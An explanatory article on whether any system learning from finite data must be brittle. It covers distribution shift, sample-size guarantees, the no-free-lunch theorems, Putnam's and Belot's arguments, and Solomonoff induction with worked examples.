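# Whether brittleness is unavoidable for any system that learns from finite experience

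## What brittleness is and what the question asks

A brittle system works well within some range of conditions and fails abruptly outside it, often with no signal that anything is wrong. Power grids, spacecraft and software can all be brittle, but brittleness has become a persistent complaint about machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The problem may be limited to the programs that exist so far, or it may affect any system that learns from examples, since no learner, human or machine, ever gets more than a finite number of them.

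*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a toy case that contains most of the difficulty. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numerical settings) learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs until it almost never makes a mistake. By chance, every photograph it learned from has a red pixel in the top-left corner. Two rules fit those photographs equally well. One is to answer according to the animal, and the other is to do that when the corner is red but give the opposite answer when it is yellow. Nothing in the training data rules out that the network will follow the second rule and mislabel every photograph with a yellow corner. A network can represent that rule almost as easily as the first.

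As Aaronson and colleagues point out, nobody seriously expects a real network to make this mistake. The puzzle is where that confidence comes from, since it cannot come from the photographs. David Hume raised the same puzzle when he asked what justifies expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, and Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle of 1946 has the same form as the yellow pixel example.

The training distribution is the source of a learner's examples, with a probability for each case it can produce. In the photograph example, it is whatever mix of cameras, pets and owners the photographs came from. The distribution's support is the set of cases it can produce. A three-legged cat is rare but within the support, while a yellow-cornered photograph is outside it if this source yields only red corners. Deployment is the use of the trained system in the world, on cases it did not learn from. Distribution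 shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases that turn up in deployment.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as with a new camera. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, as when the classifier moves to an animal shelter that takes in nine dogs for every cat. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes over time, as when users change what they count as junk mail and an old filter still applies their previous definition. In adversarial shift, somebody chooses the inputs to cause mistakes.

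The photographs fit both the plain rule and the swapping rule, so a learner needs some other basis for preferring one. Whatever makes it prefer one rule to another when both fit the data is called its inductive bias. In a neural network, this bias comes from the network's design and the procedure that adjusts its settings. In a person, it may be no more than a sense that corner pixels have nothing to do with dogs. Every learner needs an inductive bias because logic alone forces no connection between the cases it has seen and the cases it has not. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any method that makes meaningful predictions must therefore start from a bias that its data did not supply.

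### What learning theory promises

Statistical learning theory does offer a guarantee, and a strong one. Suppose that a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, that one rule in the set is always right, and that the learner returns some rule that makes no mistake on its m training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the returned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided that

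m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the set and ln is the natural logarithm. Lecture slides from VUB, a university in Brussels, credit the result to Haussler in 1988.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof. A rule is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule makes no errors on m independent examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). The set contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them makes no errors is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

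With a million candidate rules, a tolerated error of 1% and 95% confidence, ln |H| is about 13.8 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0. Dividing their sum by 0.01 gives about 1,700 examples. After that many photographs, a rule that is wrong 1% of the time has less than one chance in 20 million of still looking perfect, and the chance that any of a million such rules still looks perfect is less than one in 20. The number of rules matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula, and a billion rules would require only about 2,400 examples. The tolerated error matters more, since cutting it to 0.1% multiplies the number of examples by ten. If no rule in the set is perfect, a companion theorem in Zhao still guarantees an estimate of every rule's error to within one percentage point, but it requires about 87,500 examples.

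The guarantee holds for any source of photographs. According to course notes from the University of Washington, though, the cases that measure success must come from the same source as the training cases. If the million candidates include the plain rule and the swapping rule, both fit the training record. The guarantee is true of both, since neither makes an error on red-cornered photographs and the source contains no others. But the swapping rule is wrong on every yellow-cornered photograph, while the plain rule is always right. Even a billion red-cornered photographs would leave the two rules tied, just as 1,700 did, so the problem with finite experience is sometimes its range rather than its amount.

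Zhao writes the error in deployment as the error on the training distribution plus the error added by moving to a different one. The sample-size bound limits only the first term. For the swapping rule, the second term depends on how many photographs have yellow corners. If 5% of the photographs in deployment have them, the classifier scores a respectable 95% while getting all of those photographs wrong, even though anyone could sort them by eye.

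Modern networks do well on new cases from the same source as their training examples. The standard bounds do not explain even this success, because the networks can represent so many rules relative to the number of examples they get. The absence of a guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a system will fail.

### Failing, failing abruptly and failing without warning

Definitions of brittleness vary in breadth. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* counts any loss of performance on inputs that depart from the training distribution. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, requires that a system perform well within some bounds and break easily beyond them. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, describes a sudden collapse when events challenge a system's boundaries, and gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an example.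 The narrower sense is more useful, because almost everything does somewhat worse in strange conditions and the broad definition would therefore count almost everything as brittle.

Whether a system is brittle in the narrow sense is then a question of fact, and the answer can be no. Lohn doubted that the deep networks of 2020 met either half of the definition. They were not reliable enough within their bounds. A classifier processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to meet even the lowest aviation standard, one failure in a thousand hours, and the best image classifiers of the time were right on their first guess less than 90% of the time. The networks also did not fail suddenly at an edge. Their accuracy declined smoothly as the test data moved further from the training distribution, at a rate Lohn found sometimes comparable to that of humans.

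A classifier whose accuracy falls from 99% to 90% to 75% as the light fades is failing gradually, and anyone who checks its answers can notice the decline. One that stays at 99% until the corner pixel turns yellow, and then gets everything wrong, fails abruptly. An abrupt failure can still come with a warning. If the classifier's stated confidence dropped sharply along with its accuracy, a person could take over when the pixel turned yellow, and the damage would be small.

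Slow failure can also be silent. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) uses the term "silent degradation" for cases where a model keeps answering every request while its performance drifts, either because the incoming data have shifted or because a supplier has changed the underlying model. An alarm that checks only whether the service is running won't detect this drift.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured these faults separately in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using software tools. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. Most of the models coped well when the experimenters made tools fail or changed the format of the data, but many did worse when the experimenters merely reworded the instructions. The results on warning are mixed. The stated confidence of recent models matches their average success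 rate better than that of earlier models. The ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, task by task, has generally improved on a simulation of airline customer service but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models got worse. If a model states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds at 90% of them, its confidence matches its average success rate perfectly but doesn't help the user identify which tasks to check.

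### Three different claims

People who say that brittleness is unavoidable may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The logical claim is that for every learner there is some conceivable world in which it fails. In the yellow pixel example, the pixel may be an accident, in which case the plain rule is right. Or an archivist may have used yellow corners to mark photographs whose labels are to be read in reverse, in which case the plain rule is wrong about every one of them. A learner that has seen only red corners cannot distinguish the two worlds, so any label it gives a yellow-cornered photograph is wrong in one of them. Only proof can settle the logical claim. A proof that some learner succeeds in every conceivable world would refute it, but accidents on real roads and runs of successes are not evidence either way.

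The practical claim is that every learner will meet situations in our actual world in which it fails badly. This does not follow from the logical claim, because the world in which a learner fails may be one that nobody lives in, like the archivist's. We can look for evidence about the practical claim by observing how often new kinds of situation arise, and whether the rate of bad failures keeps falling or levels off as a system learns from more of them. But the claim also covers learners that nobody has built yet, so a long list of failures by existing systems supports it only if there is some reason to think their successors will share the cause. Woods argues that surprises at the boundary are a regular part of operating any system, because all systems have finite resources and the world keeps changing. Since 1987, Woods has argued against the recurring hope that the next advance in AI will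 end these surprises.

If a learner went a long time without failing as conditions changed, that would be strong evidence against the practical claim. Such a record would still need careful interpretation, because the people around a system often adapt to cover its shortfalls. Woods regards this as the usual pattern, with systems being more brittle than the people responsible for them realise but failing less often than one would expect from their design.

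The comparative claim is that learned systems will continue to fail more sharply or less predictably than people do. Testing it would require giving people and machines the same unfamiliar cases, then comparing how fast each gets worse and how well each detects its own decline. The smooth declines Lohn found are evidence against the claim, at least for the networks of 2020 and the kinds of shift in those experiments. Rabanser and colleagues show that much newer systems are still sensitive to wording and still give poor warning of failure, but their study evaluated only models, so it cannot settle a comparison with people. The claim is also partly a forecast, so the trend across generations of systems matters more than the gap on any one date. The comparative claim could well be false while the practical claim is true, if people fail just as suddenly.

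The case that brittleness is unavoidable rests on three grounds. The no-free-lunch theorems prove that no learner does better than its rivals, or succeeds, on all possible problems. Many different rules can fit the available data equally well, which is called underspecification. And the world keeps producing rare events and changing conditions. The opposing case rests on universal induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable explanation and favours those with short programs, and on the view that a learner that finds causes, not just correlations, can also succeed in new conditions. Some researchers accept parts of both cases. For example, Ebtekar and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems and present universal induction as the basis of the only known answer to them.

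## The no-free-lunch argument that every learner must fail somewhere

Hume wrote in 1739–40 that however often two things have occurred together, we have "no reason to draw any inference concerning any object beyond those" that we have experienced. The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* traces a series of proofs in computer science back to this remark. David Wolpert published the best known of them in 1996.

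*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that Hume's argument about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, has two halves. The first is that logic alone cannot show that induction will succeed, because there is no contradiction in supposing that it will fail tomorrow. The second is that induction's good record so far cannot show this either, because trusting a past record to continue is itself induction. The no-free-lunch theorems give the first half a mathematical form. The second half applies to any proposal to learn from experience which learners to trust.

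Wolpert's 1996 paper, *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counts mistakes only on cases outside the training set, because a learner could get the training cases right by memorising them. The target rule is the true connection between cases and answers. For any two learning algorithms, A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many possible target rules on which A makes fewer such mistakes as there are on which B does.

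Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the argument with a learner that predicts, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. This is true whether the learner predicts that the pattern will continue, predicts that it will break, or always predicts "tasty". If all eight histories are equally likely, every learner is wrong half the time on average.

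In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists with the same set of candidate methods. One tests the methods on held-back data and adopts the one that predicts best, a standard procedure called cross-validation. The other runs the same test and adopts the worst. Across all possible target rules, the second scientist beats the first as often as the reverse, when each win is weighted by its size. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to produce a rule on which the second scientist wins, and that no real scientist would work this way. But nobody has written down the assumption about the world that makes the first scientist's method better.

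### The counting proof

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland prove a simple version of the theorem by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a rule assigns one output to each input. A learner has observed the right output for m of the inputs. The number of rules that agree with everything it has seen is

k^(n − m)

because each of the n − m unseen inputs could still have any of k outputs. Now pick one unseen input and one possible output for it. Exactly k^(n − m − 1) of the surviving rules give that output. Since this number is the same for every output, each possible answer has the same share of the surviving rules, one in k.

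Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example in which the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict what 0 goes to. There are 19^16 rules, about 288 quintillion, that fit the three observations. For each of the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion of these rules give that answer.

Most people would say 0, on the theory that the output equals the input. Another rule that fits is

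x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where one divides the result by 19 and keeps the remainder. The product is zero at each of the three observed inputs, so the rule matches the data perfectly. At input 0, however, it gives −352, which leaves a remainder of 9.

The sample-size guarantee for small sets of rules is the same for both answers, so it gives no reason to prefer the first. The first rule belongs to the set of straight lines, which has 361 members here, and the second belongs to a set of the same size, the cubic rules that begin x³ − 4x². Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the second set feels rigged, but that feeling is itself an inductive bias.

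The guarantee also does not cover whether a small set contains any rule that fits the data. If the true rule were drawn at random from all 19^19 possibilities, the chance that some straight line would fit ten observed points would be about one in 17 billion. A learner can consider only a few rules to protect itself against those that fit by luck, or consider a great many to ensure that one fits, but no proof gives it both without an assumption about the world.

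A learner that starts by giving every rule the same probability does no better. After the three observations, it still gives each possible answer at input 0 a probability of one in 19, and it would do the same after seeing all 18 of the other inputs.

### A bad task for every learner

A widely used 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David states a no-free-lunch theorem that doesn't average over all possible worlds, so it avoids the obvious objection that nobody has to face that average. *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides from NTUA, a university in Athens, gives the theorem in full. Let X be the set of possible inputs, and let the learner see m examples, where m is less than half the size of X. Then for any learner that sorts inputs into two classes, there is a distribution of cases for which some rule classifies every case correctly, so the task is learnable, but the learner has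 an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The proof takes 2m equally likely inputs and labels each by a coin toss. The learner sees at most m of them. On the rest, which make up at least half the total, its guesses are right half the time on average, so its average error over all the inputs is at least 1/4. Because this is an average over all labellings, at least one labelling must give an average error that high, and that labelling is the difficult task described in the theorem. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia supply the last step, which shows that the error on this task is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. An error can never exceed 1, so if it reached 1/8 less than 1/7 of the time, its average would be below 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/8), which is exactly 1/4. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, produced a version of the theorem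 that a computer can check line by line.

The learner in this theorem fails without any distribution shift, on cases from the same source as its training examples. This is consistent with the earlier guarantee that 1,700 examples can be enough, because that guarantee applied to a million candidate rules, while here all 2^|X| possible labellings of X are candidates. With that many candidates, an error of 1/8 and a failure probability of 1/7, the earlier formula requires more than five examples for every possible input. Nobody will ever collect even half of the possible inputs in any interesting domain. For example, there are about 10^77 possible black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels.

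The bad task is unusual in that its cases are spread evenly over many inputs. A learner that meets the same thousand cases nearly every time can memorise them. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) makes this precise using Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If we know that the entropy is low, the original theorem no longer applies. The paper proves a replacement for uneven distributions, with its own limit on the number of training examples.

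### Putnam's sequence and Belot's count

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam found another way to construct a bad case. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to reduce inductive reasoning to a formal method. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, restates the argument in terms of a predictor that watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for each next symbol. Putnam required that the predictor eventually catch on to every pattern a computer could generate and that a computer could run the predictor itself, but no predictor can satisfy both requirements.

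The proof builds a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, the next symbol is one to which the predictor, given the symbols so far, assigns a probability of one half or less. The sequence is computable because a computer can run the predictor to find each symbol. Yet the predictor never learns to predict the sequence, since it never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half.

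For example, a classic rule from Laplace puts the probability of a 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) divided by (number of symbols so far + 2). Before the first symbol this is 1/2, a tie, which we can settle by choosing 0. The rule now gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the next symbol is 1, the less likely one. That brings the probability back to 1/2, and we choose 0 again. The sequence runs 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and although the pattern is obvious, Laplace's rule never gives the right symbol more than an even chance. A programmer could add a check for alternating symbols, but the recipe would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved rule. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

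A sequence that defeats a predictor need not be much more complicated than the predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues note that computing the sequence takes about as long as running the predictor. They also consider a predictor that must output 0 or 1 instead of probabilities. It gets every symbol of its defeating sequence wrong, although at least one of the two constant guesses, "always 0" or "always 1", would be right at least half the time.

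*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows that every learner fails on more infinite sequences of 0s and 1s than it succeeds on. Belot calls the results "absolute" because they do not depend on assigning probabilities to worlds. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The rest of the sequence is then exactly what the learner would produce if its own predictions were fed back to it, so the finite record up to that point determines the whole sequence. All finite records can be put in a numbered list, and therefore so can the learner's successes. No list can contain all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, so the failures form a larger infinity than the successes.

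Belot then relaxes the standard, allowing a learner to make mistakes forever as long as their share of all predictions shrinks to zero. The sequences on which the learner succeeds are now as numerous as those on which it fails, but they still form what mathematicians call a meagre set. A game illustrates why. Two players take turns adding blocks of symbols to a growing sequence, one trying to make the learner succeed and the other trying to make it fail. The second player can always win by adding enough wrongly predicted symbols at every turn to bring the share of mistakes back to one half. Belot proves related results for learners that forecast probabilities, and for the case where both the learner and the sequence are computable. In the computable case, the sets of successes and failures match in size and in ordinary topology, so Belot uses a more refined notion of meagreness to show that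 successes are rarer.

A meagre set can still be highly probable, however. The sequences in which the share of 1s converges to one half form a meagre set, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. Belot's results show that the sequences on which a learner succeeds are rare among all possible sequences, but they don't show how likely the learner is to encounter one.

They also count against the idea that all learners are equally good. Belot shows that every learner has an "evil twin", which makes the opposite prediction each time and succeeds on none of the same sequences. But for any learner there is also another that succeeds on all the same sequences and more. So in Belot's setting no learner is the best, but some are strictly better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this conflicts with Wolpert's claim that learners are equivalent.

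### Learning which learners to trust

Engineers keep the learning methods that have worked, and natural selection has shaped animal brains for hundreds of millions of years. We therefore seem to have learned from experience which biases suit our world.

Ebtekar and colleagues answer by applying their counting proof a second time, to a series of problems that each have their own true rule. They can even let the learner see the whole rule after finishing each problem. The series is then a function from problem numbers to rules, so predicting the next rule is an ordinary learning problem and the same count applies. If the output equalled the input in each of the first thousand problems, the next rule could still be any of 19^19 (about 2 × 10^24), and each of these comes next in an equal share of the series that remain possible.

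In a toy version of evolution, an infinite population of creatures is born, each with a fixed rule. Every day brings one input, and the creatures that give the wrong output die. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors have rules that give the correct outputs for those inputs. If the original population contained every rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive a fourth day with a new input. Selection favours rules that fit past inputs, but it improves the odds on new ones only if some rules were more common than others to begin with.

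Wolpert makes a similar argument about probabilities. He accepts that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems, but he compares algorithms across every distribution the problems might have. If algorithm A beats algorithm B under some of these distributions, B beats A by a corresponding amount under the rest, so the lack of uniformity is not by itself a reason to prefer A. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the point beyond the theorems, arguing that any procedure for checking whether one's assumptions are adequate has assumptions of its own.

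The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism" and offers meta-induction as a remedy. A meta-inductive learner predicts by drawing on whichever available methods have the best records. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that this is a real free lunch, arising from correlations between the errors of different methods, but objects that Schurz favours a particular distribution over worlds, one that experiments in statistical physics contradict. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that meta-induction is not tied to any distribution. Whoever is right, meta-induction can't rule out failure, because a learner that copies the best available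 method will still fail when every available method does.

### From all conceivable worlds to ours

These theorems establish the logical claim for any fixed procedure that turns data into answers. They also show that in many of the worlds where one procedure fails, another would have succeeded. Both results still hold if an engineer supplies the procedure with a model of the problem, because the two together are still a fixed procedure. The theorems do not show that the failure will be abrupt or silent. They also do not support the comparative claim, because the same proofs apply to people to the extent that people learn by a fixed procedure.

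The practical claim needs a further premise, and one candidate is that our world resembles a random draw from all possible worlds. Critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald say learning would be impossible in such a world. There would be no brittle systems either, because a brittle system works well in some range of new conditions, and every learner would perform at chance on every new case.

We also have evidence that our world has not been random like this. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 20 new photographs of cats and dogs, which has about a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a random world. Someone who initially gave a one-in-a-thousand probability to a world where the classifier is always right, and the rest to a random world, should now favour the first by about a thousand to one. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the record fits a third world just as well,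 one in which the classifier is right 20 times and then drops to chance. This is the second half of Hume's argument. But anyone who predicts such a drop needs a reason to expect it, and the counting proof contains none, since it only includes the drop as one of quintillions of possibilities.

The other candidate is an adversary. Putnam's recipe requires one who can work out what the learner will predict and then decide what happens. A goalkeeper who dives by a fixed rule faces such an opponent once a penalty taker works out the rule. In many tasks, though, the opponent has less power. Someone trying to fool the cat-and-dog classifier can choose which photograph to submit but cannot decide whether it shows a cat, so the attack works only if the classifier already makes mistakes that the attacker can find.

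Wolpert replies to critics that "the burden is on the user of a particular learning algorithm". An algorithm's performance depends on how closely it matches the problems the world presents, and on this view anyone who expects it to perform well has to explain why the match should hold. Wolpert treats the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the burden is on Wolpert to justify treating all worlds alike, or assigning them probabilities at all.

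Anyone who makes a claim about brittleness in our world needs to give a reason for it, whether the claim is that a system will cope with new conditions or that every possible system will fail badly in them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bases a general case for optimism on a preference for simple explanations, but *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats this kind of preference as a substantive assumption that itself needs support.

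A more modest answer is to stop looking for one assumption that covers everything. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up, says that although every inference needs some assumption, Hume was wrong to conclude that all inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The cat-and-dog classifier depends on corner pixels being irrelevant, while a weather forecast depends on something else. Engineers can often test such specific assumptions, although each test relies on further assumptions. Specific assumptions can also fail one at a time. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the assumption behind a diagnostic program may no longer hold, even though nature remains uniform.

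## The universal-induction argument that a general enough learner escapes

Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, assumes only that some computer program could have produced the data, whatever the task. An engineer who instead makes a separate assumption for each task has to notice when one of them stops holding. If a learner needed only Solomonoff's assumption, a new camera or hospital scanner would not by itself make that assumption false. The case for such a learner combines a mathematical guarantee with evidence that real data and neural networks both tend towards patterns that short programs can describe.

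### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) contrasts a string of a million 1s, which has a very short description, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably need one about a million bits long.

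Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n − k + 1) programs of n − k bits or less, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than itself. The no-free-lunch average counts all possible data equally, so it consists almost entirely of data with no pattern to find. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier of limited size does appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough. On this view, a learner that favours simple patterns gives up little, because no learner could learn anything in most of the worlds it neglects.

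### The mixture and its regret bound

Solomonoff's predictor treats every program as a possible explanation of the data. Imagine feeding a computer an endless series of coin tosses as its program. The tosses begin with any particular program of k bits with probability 2^(−k), so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The predictor's probability for a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

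M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. It then forecasts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the two possible continuations.

A short proof shows how well this works. Let ν₁, ν₂ and so on be the rival explanations, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The mixture gives x the probability

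ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every i. Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ)

The left side is the mixture's log loss, the total penalty for being less than certain of each symbol that occurred. Giving the true symbol a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 adds ten. A predictor's regret against a rival is its total log loss minus the rival's on the same data, so the mixture's regret against rival i is at most log₂(1/wᵢ), or k bits if the rival's weight is 2^(−k). The proof requires no assumptions about where the data came from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose every symbol.

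Suppose that the data follow a deterministic rule with a program of k bits. The rule loses nothing, because it gives every true symbol a probability of 1, and so the mixture loses at most k bits over the infinite future. The mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the true next symbol a probability below one half, so this can happen at most k times. A program of 1,000 bits, the size of a line or two of text, can generate a trillion symbols, and the mixture would give at most 1,000 of them a probability below one half.

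Real data are noisy, so the best available program may give only probabilities. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) state Solomonoff's bound for this case in *Learning Universal Predictors*. The expected sum, over all future steps, of the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones is at most K ln 2, where K is the length of the shortest program for the source. If K is 1,000 bits, the expected sum is at most about 693, so the predictor can misjudge a symbol's probability by 0.1 or more on an average of at most about 69,300 steps, out of infinitely many.

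The bound also holds when the pattern in the data changes, so a long record under the old pattern doesn't prevent the predictor from learning the new one. Suppose the data are all 0s until about step one million and all 1s afterwards. A program for this sequence must contain the step number, which takes about 20 bits (2^20 is slightly more than a million), plus a few bits to mark where the number ends. The switch therefore adds only about 20 bits to the total the predictor can lose, and a switch at step one billion would add about 30.

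The same reasoning applies to the yellow pixel. Suppose the program for the swapping rule is 30 bits longer than the program for the plain rule. Both rules fit however many red-cornered photographs the predictor sees, so the plain rule's weight stays about a billion times the swapping rule's. If yellow corners are an accident, the predictor labels yellow-cornered photographs correctly from the start, but in the archivist's world it gets the first one badly wrong, loses about 30 bits and discards the plain rule as soon as it learns the true label.

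### When the errors come and what they cost

The bound limits the total loss but, as Lattimore and Hutter note, does not indicate when the errors will occur. A predictor with a bound of 1,000 bits may lose most of them in its first hour, or lose 30 of them on a single day many years later.

In the switching sequence, the ideal learner can incur most of its loss in a single step. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the probability it gives to a 1 shrinks towards zero as a run of 0s gets longer. Otherwise it would keep predicting worse than the simple rule "always 0". If the switch comes at an arbitrary step near one million, the probability of a 1 at that point is roughly one in a million, and that step accounts for most of the 20 bits of loss. The error is abrupt and comes without warning after a nearly perfect record, but the learner recovers sooner than a brittle system would.

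Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a more guarded version that starts afresh at each episode. It can look up earlier episodes but does not have to treat them as the beginning of the same sequence. The probability it assigns to a 1 never falls below some fixed level, however long the earlier run of 0s. But its regret bound applies to each episode separately, so the bound on total regret grows with the number of episodes. Even a learner with unlimited computing power faces a trade-off between trusting a long-standing pattern and staying ready for it to break.

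The bound also doesn't measure harm, so twenty bits lost on tomorrow's temperature count the same as twenty bits lost on whether a bridge will hold. The guarantee fails if the predictor must commit to 0 or 1, because Putnam's recipe then produces a sequence that defeats the universal predictor too. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that this sequence doesn't look like one that would arise naturally, since no computer could generate it.

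A more practical limitation is that the bound assumes that the predictor learns the true answer after every forecast. Many deployed classifiers never do. Lattimore and Hutter study a learner that sees a fixed set of labelled examples, picks the simplest rule that fits them and then labels everything else without correction. If the examples are a random and fairly small part of a large set of inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most roughly

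2K / m

where K is the complexity of the true rule and m is the number of examples. With a 5,000-bit rule and a million examples, this is about 1%.

The random choice of examples matters. In an illustration by Lattimore and Hutter, the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, and the right answer is always the first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 sees only the answer 0, so the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. If coin tosses had decided which strings it saw, it would very probably have found the true rule. With so few inputs, the result depends somewhat on the programming language, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this dependence to disappear with more than 1,000 inputs and a natural choice of language. The same preference for simplicity that handles the yellow pixel correctly causes this failure. In both cases,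 the training data cover only part of the range, and the outcome depends on whether the world outside that part is as simple as possible.

### Short programs in real data and real networks

This argument would be of little use if real data had no short description. Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels have one by compressing them with neural networks. A trained classifier assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method uses those probabilities to record the true labels in fewer bits. They included the bits needed to store the network and the decoding program in the compressed size. Without compression, the labels of 50,000 photographs in ten classes take about 166,000 bits. If the labels were random, the chance that any program could save even 100 of those bits would be less than one in 10^29.

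Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels compressed well on most of the spreadsheet-like datasets they tried, and on two standard collections of small photographs. They then took data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on the images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, yet the network predicted well. A guarantee based only on how much the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its performance.

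They also looked for a simplicity bias in language models, which are networks that predict the next piece of a text. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 (2020) assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula got longer, much as it does in Solomonoff's mixture, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random settings produced repetitive strings far more often than chance would.

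People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that an expert must choose a suitable method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that a program can make the choice. They calculate that if it tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, then with more than 99% probability the winner's error rate on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. Like the other sample-size guarantees, this one covers only new cases from the same source. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish between a problem that a learner cannot learn and an unusual case on which a trained model fails. Their evidence counts against the idea that our world resembles a random draw from all possible worlds, but we can infer much less from it about what happens outside the training distribution.

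Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked to the networks' design for the source of the bias. According to Sterkenburg, they repeatedly gave a network random settings and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed each time. Functions that a common file-compression method could shorten came up exponentially more often, and this hardly depended on how the settings were drawn. A preference for simple rules therefore seems to exist before training begins. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but objects to treating one compression method as a stand-in for simplicity in general. The result identifies one particular inductive bias, and researchers still need to find out which kinds of data that bias suits.

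Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks directly to approximate Solomonoff's predictor. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. With unlimited data, programs and running time, the best possible network would converge on Solomonoff's predictor, but only if the network could represent it and training could find it. The researchers call these assumptions unrealistic. Larger networks did better, and some of what they learned from the random programs carried over to other tasks. On a simpler family of sources whose optimal predictor is known, the largest networks matched that predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues add that, given the no-free-lunch theorems, the random programs cannot fully explain the networks' success, and part of it must come from a bias the networks already had.

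### What a learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum's group that real data and networks share a low-complexity structure, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to and why the structure should continue. A good record so far cannot answer the second question because, as Hume argued, inferring the future from the past already assumes that the two will be alike. In their 2026 answer, they compare the predictor only with rivals that somebody could build, rather than trying to show that the world is simple.

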